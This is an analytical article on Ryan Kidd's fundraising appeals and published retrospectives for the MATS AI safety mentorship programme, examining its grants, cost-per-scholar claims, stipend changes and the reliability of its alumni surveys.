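# Ryan Kidd's fundraising appeals and retrospectives for MATS, 2023–2025

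## What MATS is and who has paid for it

AI safety research is technical and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Much of it concerns alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend.

MATS is a mentorship programme in Berkeley, California, for people who want careers in AI safety. It began in late 2021 as SERI MATS, named after the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), later became ML Alignment and Theory Scholars, and is now called Machine Alignment, Transparency, and Security. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025, has paid for most of it. Open Philanthropy described the first run as two months of alignment research by students under a mentor. That run had 30 participants (then called scholars, now fellows) and 5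 mentors. Summer 2023 had 60 scholars and 15 mentors, and by 2025 the programme was taking about 100 scholars twice a year.

### How a cohort runs

Mentors choose which applicants get in. In Summer 2023, the fourth cohort, 461 people applied and 69 were accepted, about 15%, according to *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* (Rocket, Gil and colleagues, 2023). Most mentors set their own questions and tasks, some of them demanding. One asked applicants to spend about ten hours on a small open problem in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a neural network is computing internally. Acceptance rates ranged from 31% for one mentor to zero for another, who found nobody good enough.

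Scholars spent June studying remotely. Two mentors used a research sprint at the end of the month to narrow their groups further, which accounts for most of the drop from 69 scholars to 60. The main research phase ran for eight weeks, from 10 July to 1 September, with 50 scholars in Berkeley and 10 working remotely. MATS supplied funding, housing, an office, workshops and 23 seminars by visiting researchers.

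MATS also provided coaching, because mentors often have only an hour or two a week for each scholar and tend to spend it on technical questions. Five coaches helped with planning, productivity and career decisions. They did not tell mentors what scholars said, so that a scholar could admit to being stuck without the person who would later judge the work finding out. For the following cohort, MATS planned to let coaches brief mentors with the scholar's consent.

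Halfway through, each scholar wrote a research plan describing a way AI might cause harm, how the research would help prevent it, and what the scholar would do next. A staff member and seven alumni graded the plans. The grades helped decide who was admitted to the extension phase, which offered about four more months of supported research. Of the 33 scholars who applied, 25 got places. Sixteen went to the London Initiative for Safe AI, a shared office for safety researchers, two stayed in Berkeley, and seven worked remotely.

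### Kidd's part in it

Kidd was co-executive director of MATS from 2022 to 2026 and has been chief executive since. He finished a physics doctorate at the University of Queensland in 2023. He also co-founded the London office where most of the extension scholars worked, and he sits on its board.

The reports that bear Kidd's name are team efforts. Rocket Drew and Juan Gil were the main contributors to the Summer 2023 report. Kidd scoped, managed and edited it with support from Christian Smith, and two other colleagues helped collect and analyse the data on coaching. Drew and colleagues add that without its two main institutional donors, MATS could not have run the summer programme or kept the staff who produced the report. Because the team was measuring its own programme and depended on these donors, there is reason for caution about the numbers. But this is hardly a reason to dismiss them,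 since the team also published unflattering results, such as the finding that about a quarter of scholars skipped every discussion group of the introductory course. Kidd has written that an independent analysis by a capable team would be better than an internal one.

Any such analysis has to account for counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the programme. If a scholar finishes MATS and joins a safety laboratory that would have hired her six months later anyway, MATS gave the field six more months of her work, plus whatever it added to her skill, but not an additional researcher.

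It is unclear how much difference MATS made to the Summer 2023 cohort, because many of its members were already heading towards the field. Asked what they might have done instead, and free to pick several answers, half said independent research, 46% said studying on their own and 41% said a job at a technology company. Rocket and colleagues report that only 17 of the 60 scholars answered a separate optional survey. Nine of them thought they would have used the summer "somewhat less usefully" without MATS and the other eight "much less usefully", though they could only guess.

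Kidd has argued that without programmes like MATS, junior researchers would win some funding, move to a research hub and wait there, "hoping that a mentor responds to their emails", while safety organisations kept struggling to grow. On that view, access to mentors is scarce, and funding would-be researchers directly would do little to provide it.

The same reasoning applies to donors. A gift makes a difference only to the extent that other funders would not have covered the cost, so it matters who they were.

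### The institutional grants

MATS seems to have had no charity of its own before 2024, so for its first two and a half years it received its grants through other organisations. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that handles hiring and purchasing for university research groups, took the first grants as SERI's partner. AI Safety Support, a charity that helped people enter the field, joined BERI for the third cohort. By November 2023 the grant descriptions no longer mentioned Stanford, and Open Philanthropy was funding BERI for "its collaboration with AI Safety Support". The descriptions do not include how the two charities divided the costs.

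Open Philanthropy funded the London program separately. Its *Conjecture — SERI MATS Program in London* (2022) covers office space and operations for an extension phase hosted by Conjecture, an AI company there, and *Conjecture — SERI MATS (2023)* (2023) covers the next extension phase.

The changeover came in 2024, when Open Philanthropy split its support for the sixth and seventh cohorts between AI Safety Support and the programme's new charity, MATS Research. Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* (2024) records the first award, and its *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* (2024) records a larger one a month later. Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for much of what Open Philanthropy recommends, gives the same figure for the larger award in an entry of the same title (2024). An aggregator, Longterm Wiki, lists an October 2024 grant for an extension in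 *AI Safety Support — MATS Program Extension*.

The other institutional source is the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), which organises grants mainly for Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype. Its evaluators each state how much they would value a further dollar to each applicant, and an algorithm lets them take turns allocating the money. Some applicants get an advance, called a Speculation Grant, before the round ends, and in 2023 MATS got one of $885,000. The evaluators then recommended $48,000, and a parallel process called Lightspeed Grants, also funded largely by Tallinn, recommended $297,818. Under the fund's rules the larger advance replaced both, so MATS received more than two and a half times the two recommendations combined.

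Later sums were smaller. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $639,000, and its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $289,000. Both totals include advances already awarded.

| Date | Funder | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2021 | Open Philanthropy | BERI | $195,000 | First cohort |
| Apr 2022 | Open Philanthropy | BERI | $1,008,127 | Second cohort |
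| Oct 2022 | Open Philanthropy | Conjecture | $457,380 | London extension |
| Nov 2022 | Open Philanthropy | BERI | $2,047,268 | Third cohort |
| Nov 2022 | Open Philanthropy | AI Safety Support | $1,538,000 | Third cohort |
| Apr 2023 | Open Philanthropy | Conjecture | $245,000 | Third cohort, London extension |
| Jun 2023 | Open Philanthropy | BERI | $428,942 | Fourth cohort |
| Jun 2023 | Open Philanthropy | AI Safety Support | $1,240,840 | Fourth cohort |
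| Nov 2023 | Open Philanthropy | BERI | $2,641,368 | MATS, no cohort named |
| Nov 2023 | Open Philanthropy | AI Safety Support | $732,631 | Winter 2023–24 cohort |
| Late 2023 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | BERI | $885,000 | General support |
| Late 2023 | Survival and Flourishing Fund (Lightspeed Grants) | BERI | $282,300 | MATS London Ltd |
| May 2024 | Open Philanthropy | AI Safety Support | $2,381,609 | Sixth and seventh cohorts |
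| Jun 2024 | Open Philanthropy | MATS Research | $3,382,029 | Sixth and seventh cohorts |
| Oct 2024 | Open Philanthropy, per Longterm Wiki | AI Safety Support | $709,567 | Extension for up to 10 mentors and scholars |
| 2024 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | MATS Research | $639,000 | General support |
| 2025 | Open Philanthropy | MATS Research | $2,321,550 | Research projects, Winter 2024–25 |
| May 2025 | Open Philanthropy | MATS Research | $23,648,000 (reported) | Two years of support |
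| 2025 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | MATS Research | $289,000 | General support |

Excluding the reported May 2025 award, Open Philanthropy's grants come to about $19.3 million. About $13.6 million of that went to organisations other than MATS Research, so anyone who searches for the programme under its present name will miss most of its early funding. The May 2025 award is larger than all the earlier Open Philanthropy grants combined.

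Open Philanthropy's grants fell from about $3.8 million for the third cohort, counting its London extension, to under $1.7 million for the fourth. Rocket and colleagues describe the fourth cohort as "funding-constrained" and thank the Survival and Flourishing Fund's Speculation Grant donors alongside Open Philanthropy for supporting it. The $885,000 advance was probably part of this support, though the fund's announcement does not tie it to a particular cohort.

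Open Philanthropy's aims are harder to establish, because its public descriptions of the grants run to a few sentences each and contain no estimate of results. It filed the early grants under risks from advanced AI. In June 2023 it funded a single cohort through two grants, filing the one to BERI under AI risk and the one to AI Safety Support under "growing and empowering the community" of people working on global catastrophes. It filed the 2024 grants for the sixth and seventh cohorts under capacity building. That is consistent with funding MATS at least as much to develop future researchers as for the research they produce over a summer. The repeated renewals show that Open Philanthropy stayed confident in MATS, but they don't show what it based that confidence on.

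### What funders' preferences do to the choice of mentors

Scholars work on their mentors' agendas, so anyone who influences the choice of mentors also influences the research. The MATS executive team chooses mentors from people who volunteer. According to Rocket and colleagues, the team considers how much a mentor's agenda might reduce catastrophic risk, whether the agenda is worth exploring even if it may fail, how experienced the mentor is, what the mentor would do without MATS, and how the choice would shape the wider field.

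It then assigns places one at a time, each to the mentor with whom another scholar seems likely to do the most good. An experienced mentor might get four scholars before a newcomer gets one, but the newcomer might get a first scholar before the experienced mentor gets an eighth. MATS usually names mentors' time as its tightest limit, but in Summer 2023 its grants limited the number of scholars, because the money ran out before the team reached the end of the list.

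A reader of the report on that cohort objected to the mix of projects. About a third involved evaluations or demonstrations of what AI models can do, and a fifth involved mechanistic interpretability. The reader worried that MATS was favouring work with quick, legible results over more speculative and neglected ideas, and guessed that both shares might need to be half as large or less.

Kidd replied in December 2023 that MATS was mainly a programme for "prosaic" alignment, meaning research on systems built much like today's, and that projects which often "touch reality" tended to be the most promising. He said the cohort had also supported several less fashionable agendas, including agent foundations, the mathematical study of goal-directed systems. He added that the selection of mentors was "somewhat conditioned on the preferences of our funders". He said MATS largely agreed with those preferences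 but wanted more varied funders so that it could back more speculative research, and he asked readers to tell him of any large funders.

This was a candid statement for a fundraiser to make in public, and Kidd was in a position to know. It is less clear how strong the effect was. Kidd didn't name any mentor whom a funder had ruled out, and according to another reply from MATS in the same discussion, the programme had turned away only about two of the people who offered to mentor. If funders shaped the list, they probably did so less by vetoing mentors than through the number of places they paid for, or by discouraging people with unusual agendas from offering to mentor.

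Funders also influenced which scholars were selected for the extension phase. The executive team favoured scholars who had already won an outside grant, usually from Open Philanthropy or the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller grantmaker in the same field. Rocket and colleagues explain that such a grant gave MATS an external judgement of the scholar's research. When the grant came from Open Philanthropy, however, that judgement came from the programme's largest donor.

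By 2025, MATS still did not have the varied institutional funding Kidd wanted. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave less with each round, while Open Philanthropy's support grew. Even before the May 2025 award, Open Philanthropy had supplied about 90% of the money in the table. During these years, Kidd also asked individuals for money through Manifund, a website where people fund projects in public.

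## What Kidd asked donors for and what their money bought

Kidd opened an appeal on Manifund in October 2023 with a goal of $1,000,000, and by late 2025 it had raised about $290,000. He also made two shorter appeals on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. In all three, he told donors how much it would cost to fund one more scholar. That figure changed several times, and he rarely explained what it included.

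### The Manifund appeal

On the Manifund page, MATS asked for general support, which could go to stipends, housing, office rent, food, computing, travel, contractors or payroll. It put the cost of taking one scholar through the whole programme at about $35,000, excluding staff time. Open Philanthropy had recently agreed to cover the organisation's basic running costs for twelve months, but not the cost of another cohort. A donor could therefore reasonably assume that the eight staff were already paid for and that a gift would fund places for scholars, although MATS could also spend it on salaries.

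The donor here wants to know the marginal cost, which is the cost of adding one more scholar to a cohort that is already going ahead. The average cost is the whole cost of a cohort, including staff, divided by the number of scholars. It is usually higher, because a programme with 60 scholars doesn't need another director to take a 61st. Marginal cost is the right measure for judging what a further gift will do, provided the money adds a scholar, while average cost is better for judging whether the programme as a whole is worth funding.

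In 2024 Kidd reported that Manifund donors had paid for 8.5 additional scholars in the Winter 2023–24 cohort, at $22,400 each, a cost calculated afterwards. His public Manifund account lists nine early gifts totaling $190,178, which he withdrew all at once. Dividing that total by $22,400 gives about 8.5, the number of scholars he reported.

Kidd did not break down the $22,400. MATS had advertised a $12,000 stipend for that cohort, to be paid by AI Safety Support. If the $22,400 included the stipend, about $10,400 remained for ten weeks of housing, food, travel and office space in Berkeley, which would leave little money for staff.

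For Summer 2024, Kidd quoted $24,400. The cohort had 1,220 applicants, and he expected to accept 3–5% of them, about the admission rate of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He again expected less money than the ideal programme would need. He later announced that the cohort needed no more money and directed further gifts to the following winter's cohort. He gave no reason, but the roughly $5.8 million that Open Philanthropy awarded for those two cohorts in May and June 2024 probably closed the gap. A gift made shortly before the announcement may have added nobody to the summer cohort and left MATS with more to spend on the next one.

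### Who gave, and why

The account lists 43 gifts to MATS without naming the donors. Two gifts, of $150,000 and $80,000, make up 79% of the total. After the second of these and a $1,040 gift that followed, the page raised less than $20,000 more.

Tristan Hume, a Manifund regrantor whom the site had given a budget to distribute, was among the donors who explained why they gave. Hume wrote of being impressed by the programme's alumni and gave the example of Marius Hobbhahn, whose interpretability research at MATS had helped inform the strategy of the interpretability team at Anthropic, an AI company. Hobbhahn went on to co-found Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. MATS later named Hume as one of the donors without whom it could not have run the winter cohort, so one of the two large gifts was probably Hume's.

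Neel Nanda, a regular MATS mentor, was just as enthusiastic but gave only a token sum. He thought that mentoring through MATS had let him train many more people than he could have alone, and that several of his scholars had gone on to very high-impact roles. He gave little because he was donating in a Manifund matching round, which he considered poorly placed to fill "a large funding opportunity" like MATS. Michaël Rubens Trazzi gave a small sum for a similar reason. The round used quadratic funding, a matching formula that gives more weight to the number of donors than to the size of their gifts, so even a token gift helped direct matching funds to MATS.

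Nanda's reasoning is a fair objection to the whole appeal. If a programme needs millions of dollars a year and has a large institutional funder, someone with $500 may do more good by giving to a project that has no such funder. The objection is weaker for a gift of $150,000, which paid for six or seven people at the cost per person Kidd reported.

The $1,040 gift came from 26 respondents to a survey of people in effective altruism and AI alignment, run by the technology company AE Studio. Each chose to send $40 to MATS. Another reader, Craig Falls, wanted to give from a donor-advised fund, an account from which people recommend gifts to charities, and found that he could send the money to BERI with a note that it was for MATS. The Manifund total therefore leaves out at least some of what individuals gave.

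### Rationed places and a lower stipend

Kidd's claim that the winter donors added scholars is believable because money limited the size of that cohort. MATS accepted 15% of 429 applicants and ended up with 63 scholars, fewer than its mentors wanted. As in the summer before, the executive team gave out places in order of expected value until the money ran out. MATS also prefers to spend its money on the next cohort rather than save it for later ones, so a gift could fund a place quite quickly. Because money was short, MATS could give programming tests to only 20–32% of each mentor's applicants, and mentors had to read every application to decide who should take one.

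An extra gift under this system pays for the next place on the list. If the team ranks the places well, that place will be worth somewhat less than the average one, though MATS thought the applicants it narrowly turned away were strong. Extra scholars also need mentors' time, which donors don't pay for. When MATS asked mentors about taking on one more scholar, 95% said it would have taken time away from their own projects. The $22,400 doesn't include the value of that time, which could easily be thousands of dollars for a senior researcher.

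MATS made its money go further by cutting the stipend from $40 an hour in Summer 2023 to $30 in Winter 2023–24. A full-time scholar's total fell only from $12,800 to $12,000, because the winter programme ran for ten weeks and the summer research phase for eight.

MATS cut the stipend after surveying alumni, who on average would have taken part for $2,160 a month, or $13.50 an hour. Excluding the 35% who would have come for nothing, the average minimum was $3,486 a month, or $21.79 an hour. MATS settled on $4,800 a month because it would have satisfied 85% of the alumni and was still more than comparable academic programmes paid. Some alumni said their minimums were low because they had savings, a job to return to, or free housing and food from the programme. One who would have come without a stipend still valued it as a sign that the programme was serious.

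The survey covered only alumni, so it missed anyone who stayed away because the old stipend was too low. Alumni also answered knowing how much they had gained from the programme, which applicants do not know. Both problems bias the estimate towards too low a stipend. MATS acknowledged them and replied that they would arise at any stipend, which is true but does not reduce the bias. The people most likely to stay away are those who would give up the most pay by coming, such as the experienced engineers MATS was trying to attract. MATS had heard of one person whom the lower rate deterred.

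MATS estimated that cutting the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour made room for about 18 more scholars, which looks high. Over ten 40-hour weeks, the cut saved $4,000 per scholar, or $252,000 for a cohort of 63. At $22,400 a place, that pays for about 11 people. Even if stipends had been the only cost, a budget that supported 63 scholars at $30 an hour would have supported 47 at $40, a difference of 16. MATS may have counted savings outside the ten weeks. The cut was probably still worthwhile unless it drove away several of the best applicants, because 11 more places is a large gain for a cohort of that size.

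### The EA Forum appeals

In late 2024 Kidd asked EA Forum readers to support the Summer 2025 cohort at $35,000 per scholar, 43% more than he had quoted for Summer 2024. He did not explain the increase or say whether the figure included staff time. It probably did not, because it matches the figure on the Manifund page, which excluded staff time.

He also told readers that Manifund donors had by then supported about 11 additional scholars. He seems to have used the higher price of $35,000 per scholar for the later gifts. The first $190,178 accounts for 8.5 scholars, and the next $89,405 pays for another 2.6 at that price, which gives a total of about 11. At $24,400 each, the later gifts would pay for 3.7 scholars, and the total would be about 12.

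MATS had usually described mentors' time as its tightest limit, but Kidd reported 78 mentor applications for Winter 2024–25, and 48 people had already expressed interest in mentoring in Summer 2025. These numbers make it more plausible that extra money could still fund more places.

The late-2025 appeal was more ambitious. Kidd opened with figures on what alumni had gone on to do, then set out plans to expand the summer and winter cohorts of 2026 from 100 scholars to 120 each, add an autumn cohort, and start a one-to-two-year residency for senior researchers. Each additional scholar would cost $40,800, or about $1.6 million for the 40 extra places in summer and winter. That rate is a poor guide to the cost of the autumn cohort, which would need its own staff and office. Kidd gave no figure for the residency.

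| Where and when | Cohort | Price of one more scholar | What it included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifund page, from October 2023 | None named | About $35,000 | Everything except staff time |
| Manifund update, 2024 | Winter 2023–24 | $22,400 | Not itemised; calculated afterwards |
| Manifund update, 2024 | Summer 2024 | $24,400 | Not itemised |
| EA Forum, late 2024 | Summer 2025 | $35,000 | Not itemised |
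| EA Forum, late 2025 | 2026 cohorts | $40,800 | Not itemised |

Part of the last increase may come from a longer programme. The Winter 2024–25 cohort ran for ten weeks, while MATS now describes a twelve-week programme. $40,800 over twelve weeks is $3,400 per week, slightly less than the $3,500 per week from $35,000 over ten.

Kidd disclosed in the same appeal that MATS was "well-funded by Coefficient Giving". A donor might wonder why the main funder hadn't already paid for the expansion, if it knew the programme well and had plenty of money. Perhaps it thought the extra places were worth less than the existing ones, wanted other donors to share the cost, or hadn't decided yet. If it hadn't decided, a private gift might only save Coefficient Giving some money. Kidd did not explain why. MATS has since closed applications for an Autumn 2026 cohort, so that part of the plan went ahead.

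### Why the average looks so much higher

In May 2025, Open Philanthropy reportedly granted MATS $23,648,000 over two years. If MATS takes 100 scholars twice a year, the grant works out to roughly $59,000 for each of 400 scholars. This estimate of the average cost does not come from MATS or its funders. Kidd put the cost of one more scholar at $40,800.

Some of the $18,000 difference is probably each scholar's share of staff and other fixed costs. But the grant is the amount a funder gave, not the amount the programme spent. It may also pay for extensions, which can last much longer than the main programme, or for growth, which would spread it over more than 400 people. With 120 scholars in each of the two 2026 cohorts, for example, the grant per scholar drops to about $54,000.

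MATS's *Financial Transparency* page lists a payment of $11,823,980 from Coefficient Giving in July 2025, almost exactly half of the two-year grant. It also lists about $8.2 million in other payments that year from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures. If some of that $8.2 million went to the same cohorts, the $59,000 estimate is too low.

### What is public about the budget

A commenter evaluating the cost-effectiveness of various projects asked MATS what the Summer 2023 cohort had cost, including the work before and after it but not the extension. The question is the last comment under the retrospective by Rocket and colleagues, and it had no reply as of June 2026.

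The closest public figure is the $1.67 million that Open Philanthropy gave for that cohort through three grants to AI Safety Support and one to BERI, or about $28,000 per scholar. This almost certainly understates the cost, because other funders also contributed and because 60 scholars at $35,000 each, the figure on the Manifund page, would have cost $2.1 million before any staff time.

The next cohort's funding is also hard to trace. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — MATS (November 2023)* (2023) records that BERI's $2,641,368 was two grants, but does not assign either to a cohort. One of them may have covered the twelve months of running costs that MATS mentioned on Manifund. The $732,631 that Open Philanthropy gave AI Safety Support for the same winter may have been mainly for stipends, since it would pay for 61 at $12,000 each, close to the cohort's 63.

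Records are fuller from 2024, because MATS had its own charity and began to list its cash gifts. Founders Pledge, a charity through which entrepreneurs give, sent $584,000 in December 2024, about twice what the Manifund page has raised in total. In 2025 MATS received about $20.9 million in cash, of which 96% came from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures and $10,400 came from Manifund.

The 2024 tax return also covers spending. Siviq, a website that republishes data from charities' filings, lists revenue of $6,308,393 and expenses of $2,926,442. The revenue matches MATS's own list of gifts after adding $60,000 the charity was still owed, so the list is probably complete for that year. Pay and benefits came to $1,284,514, including $236,429 for the two co-executive directors. Another $1,001,411 is described only as "program specific expenses".

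Neither the filing nor any of MATS's posts contains a full budget for a cohort. Dividing the 2024 expenses by the number of scholars that year would not give the average cost of a scholar either. MATS Research reported paying no grants to individuals that year, so the scholars' stipends appear to have stayed on the books of AI Safety Support, which received $2.4 million from Open Philanthropy for the sixth and seventh cohorts. To calculate the average, an outsider would need both charities' accounts, broken down by cohort.

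## What MATS reported about its scholars and alumni

The value of a place at MATS depends mostly on what the scholar does afterwards. MATS surveyed scholars and mentors during each programme, followed up some scholars a few months later, and in 2024 asked alumni of its first four cohorts about their careers. The early reports consist largely of opinions, because the scholars had only just finished. The later ones cover jobs and papers, but many alumni did not answer.

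### Ratings from Summer 2023

At the end of the summer, MATS asked scholars how likely they were to recommend the programme to a friend or colleague. The average answer was 8.9 out of 10, and nobody gave less than 6. These ratings are good evidence that scholars liked MATS, but weak evidence that it made them better researchers.

Mentors were in a better position to judge the research. MATS asked them to rate how strongly they supported each scholar's research continuing, and Rocket and colleagues reported in their summary that mentors gave 94% of scholars a 7 or higher. Readers objected to the threshold. One pointed out that people usually treat 7 and 8 as neutral scores, so the result might mean that 6% of scholars had failed rather than that 94% had succeeded. MATS replied that mentors had given 18% of the projects a 10 and another 28% a 9. In a further comment, a reader accepted that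 46% at 9 or 10 was a good result but complained that the summary seemed intended to "oversell" it, and recommended reporting plain averages (8.1 in this case).

On the scale MATS gave mentors, 5 meant they were on the fence and 10 meant they would be very disappointed if the research stopped, so a 7 was fairly mild support. But one mentor wrote in the same discussion that they had given 7s and 8s to people who seemed exciting, and felt bad about giving a 9 or 10 unless it was obviously justified. The share of promising scholars is therefore probably between the two percentages. Rocket and colleagues add that mentors had different standards and that some didn't answer.

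In the same report, MATS wrote that some of the scholars were unlikely to do alignment research valuable enough to justify mentoring them, and that it could have identified these people when they applied. It didn't say how many there were.

Averages also matter less if a few scholars account for most of a cohort's value, which MATS considers plausible. A reader deciding whether to donate asked which scholars and research the team was most excited about, guessing that the top one to five scholars might produce most of the impact. MATS answered that it would need about 3 to 12 months to judge, and left careers for a later report.

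Scholars' estimates of their own progress were positive but modest. They rated the improvement in their technical skills at 7.2 out of 10, compared with what they would otherwise have done that summer. Their knowledge of the field's main research agendas rose by 1.75 points on a ten-point scale. By the end, 75% considered their publication record an obstacle to a career in alignment, more than at the start, perhaps because some had learned during the program what employers wanted.

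Some of the averages depend heavily on one or two people. Scholars valued their coaching at $3,705 on average, but the median was $750, and one scholar answered $40,000. About 30 people seem to have answered, so this one answer made up more than a third of the total.

### What mentors predicted in Winter 2023–24

MATS asked mentors more concrete questions the following winter. Halfway through the programme, mentors assessed 56 of the 63 scholars and chose from a list the achievements each scholar was likely to be capable of within a year. They thought 43 scholars (77%) could write a first-author paper for a top conference, 23 (41%) could get a job offer from an AI lab's safety team, and nine (16%) could found a new safety research organisation.

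Mentors made these forecasts before the scholars had finished their projects. The forecasts concern what scholars could do if they wanted to, so a mentor would not be proved wrong if a scholar never applied to a lab, or applied when it had no vacancies. Mentors may also have been optimistic because they had chosen these scholars themselves.

MATS had one outside judgement of the cohort, from the Long-Term Future Fund, which agreed to fund research extensions for 30 of the 42 scholars who applied. This is evidence that an experienced grantmaker thought their work was worth continuing, although MATS had designed its research-plan assignment around the fund's application form.

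### What happened after the extension

The best available check on the forecasts is a report on the 36 scholars from that cohort who stayed for the extension phase, from April to July 2024. MATS found about 75% of them published their research in some form, including blog posts and code.

The report is inconsistent about how many got a paper through peer review. MATS gives the figure in one place as 57% of those who published, or about 15 people, and in another as 57% of the whole group, or about 21. Even the higher figure is well below the mentors' prediction that 77% of the full cohort would get first-author papers into top conferences, which is harder. Some papers may have come out later, but the forecast looks optimistic.

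About five months after the extension, MATS surveyed and interviewed 18 of the 36. Eleven were working full-time on AI safety, four were doing some related work, and three had no paid position. Independent research was the most common occupation (six people), followed by doctoral study (four).

Most of the scholars had hoped to join a frontier lab, one of the companies that build the most capable AI models. MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to do this and succeeded, though one person had taken a technical job at a lab, but not in safety. This is hard to reconcile with the mentors' view that 41% of the cohort could get an offer from a lab's safety team. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a scholar hired by a lab straight after the main programme wouldn't have needed an extension. But mentors' endorsements had helped these scholars get into the extension, so they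 were hardly the weakest members of the cohort.

MATS attributed the unemployment partly to its own failure to prepare scholars for leaving the programme, and proposed more career coaching and backup plans. It also warned that respondents might not be typical. With 18 replies, one more or one fewer unemployed person would change the unemployment rate by nearly six percentage points.

### The 2024 alumni survey

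In September 2024, MATS published a broader analysis based on a survey of people from its first four cohorts, Winter 2021–22 to Summer 2023. Seventy-two people replied, a response rate of 46%. Of these, 49% were working or interning on alignment or control (keeping AI systems from doing harm even if they have the wrong goals), and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. MATS combined the two groups and reported that 78% were in alignment work.

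That total is not an employment rate, because it includes independent researchers, and the survey does not distinguish those with a generous grant and several collaborators from those filling the time between job applications. One respondent had been applying for safety jobs for years, had found short-term grants too stressful, and had begun to doubt that further effort would make much difference.

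The larger problem is the 54% who did not reply. A response rate of 46% implies about 157 alumni in all, of whom about 85 were silent. If none of them did alignment work, the true share would be 56 out of 157, or about 36%. If all of them did, it would be about 90%. The same calculation gives wide ranges for the other results:

| Result | Among the 72 respondents | If no non-respondent qualified | If every non-respondent qualified |
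|---|---|---|---|
| In alignment work | 78% | 36% | 90% |
| Working or interning in alignment or control | 49% | 22% | 76% |
| Independent alignment research | 29% | 13% | 68% |
| Published alignment research | 68% | 31% | 85% |

Neither extreme is likely. People who have left a field have less reason to answer a survey about it, so the true share in alignment work was probably below 78%. If non-respondents were half as likely as respondents to be in the field, for example, the share would be about 57%, still a majority but a much smaller one than MATS reported.

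Of the respondents, 54% had applied for at least one job and got past the first round of interviews. Among those who gave details, 64% had accepted an offer. That is at most about 25 people, or a third of respondents, though others may have found work without a formal application. Only 8% of these alumni thought MATS had contributed nothing to their progress in hiring. About half credited it with improving their skills, and 38% with giving them credentials that employers could recognise.

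Among the 68% who had published alignment research, the most common type of publication was a post on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the field's informal research appears. MATS also reported that 78% of respondents thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. The 78% must be a share of a smaller group, since only 68% of respondents had published anything. If that group was everyone who had published, 78% is about 38 people, or just over half of all respondents.

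Combining the two answers makes the result hard to use. Someone who says a paper "possibly" would not have happened may think the chance of that was one in ten, while "probably" means it was more likely than not. MATS did not give the split in its text, so most of the 78% could have given either answer. The other results are more precise and less impressive: 10% said MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, 14% by one to six months, and 8% said it had made the work much better.

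Alumni valued their peers at least as much as their mentors. In a survey, 82% said their peers were a significant source of the programme's value or the most valuable part of it, compared with 72% for mentorship. The least helpful mentors tended to be inexperienced or very short of time. Most alumni (63%) had met a research collaborator through MATS, but 15% had made none of the kinds of connection the survey listed.

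MATS first reported that 7% of respondents were working on AI capabilities (making AI systems more powerful), and later corrected this to 1.4%, or one person. The original count was five. Two of the five had not completed the programme in the period the survey covered, and two more had replied only in September 2024, after MATS had finalised the data for its statistics. Including the two late replies would give three people out of 74, or 4.1%. MATS argued that this would be misleading because it had also left out several other alumni who replied late. That is reasonable, and MATS still disclosed all three cases. Among the three alumni's descriptions of their work, MATS lists "Alignment and pretraining" (pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a language model), so some of them may still have been doing safety research. Non-response matters here too, because alumni who had gone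 to build more powerful AI might be especially reluctant to tell a safety programme about it.

MATS also asked alumni whether the programme had harmed any of the outcomes they reported. Many said no. One thought a machine learning engineering job would have taught them more engineering, another had strained relations with their doctoral supervisor by leaving for a while to do unrelated work, and a third said the research proposal and talk had taken time from research. One alumnus was now likely to go into technical research because of MATS, but was less than 70% sure this was good. The most negative reply came from someone who left feeling out of place in the AI safety community and less interested in the field, though they did not put all the blame on MATS. MATS published a selection of the answers without counting them, so they show that some alumni had bad experiences but not how common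 these were.

### The figures in the 2025 appeal

By late 2025, Kidd was reporting the figures more briefly and with more confidence. In his EA Forum appeal for the 2026 cohorts, he wrote that MATS had 446 alumni and more than 120 papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review. He also wrote that 80% of alumni from before 2025 worked on AI safety and that 10% had founded safety organisations or teams.

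The papers are the easiest of these to check. Kidd reported a combined h-index of 37, meaning that 37 of them had at least 37 citations each. MATS later reported more than 150 papers with over 7,400 citations, an average of nearly 50 each. Other researchers are clearly using this work, but it is harder to know how much of it depended on MATS, since mentors often set the research questions and might have pursued them with other junior colleagues.

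The 80% is harder to assess. The appeal did not define working on AI safety, so a reader could not tell whether it included doctoral students or unpaid independent researchers. Kidd also didn't say how many alumni MATS had managed to trace. MATS had said in 2024 that it was looking up where each alumnus worked, because the survey was incomplete and the information was usually public. If the 80% comes from a nearly complete search, it is much better evidence than the survey's 78%, but if it covers only the alumni who were easy to trace, it has much the same weakness as the survey.

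MATS also stopped limiting the claim to people who had finished before 2025. In advertising its Summer 2026 programme, it said that about 80% of alumni "now work directly in AI safety/security". The total of 446 probably includes about 200 scholars from the two 2025 cohorts. Eighty percent of the remaining 250 or so is about 200 people, while 80% of 446 is about 357. The broader claim could be true, but it covers many people who had only recently finished and might still have been in an extension.

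### An outside count

The closest thing to an independent check is Christopher Clay's *Where do AI safety fellows go*, which covers nine fellowships in AI safety and governance. Clay reviewed the profiles of 647 people, 218 of them from MATS, and estimated that about 80% still worked in AI safety.

Clay's 80% supports Kidd's figure less than it seems to. It is an average over all nine fellowships, with no separate result for MATS. Clay used AI tools to extract the data, decided by eye who counted as working in the field, and called the result "directional rather than conclusional". The dataset also includes some people who were still on a fellowship.

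Clay found people through LinkedIn, so the dataset omits anyone who did not mention a fellowship there. Clay estimated that it covers a third to a half of all alumni. If nobody outside it worked in AI safety, the true share would be between 27% and 40%. One reader noticed that the dataset had 218 people from MATS, fewer than half of the 446 alumni MATS claimed, and suspected bias. Someone who has left the field may see no reason to list MATS, while a senior researcher may remove it to avoid unwanted messages. The reader thought the first was more likely, which would make the 80% too high.

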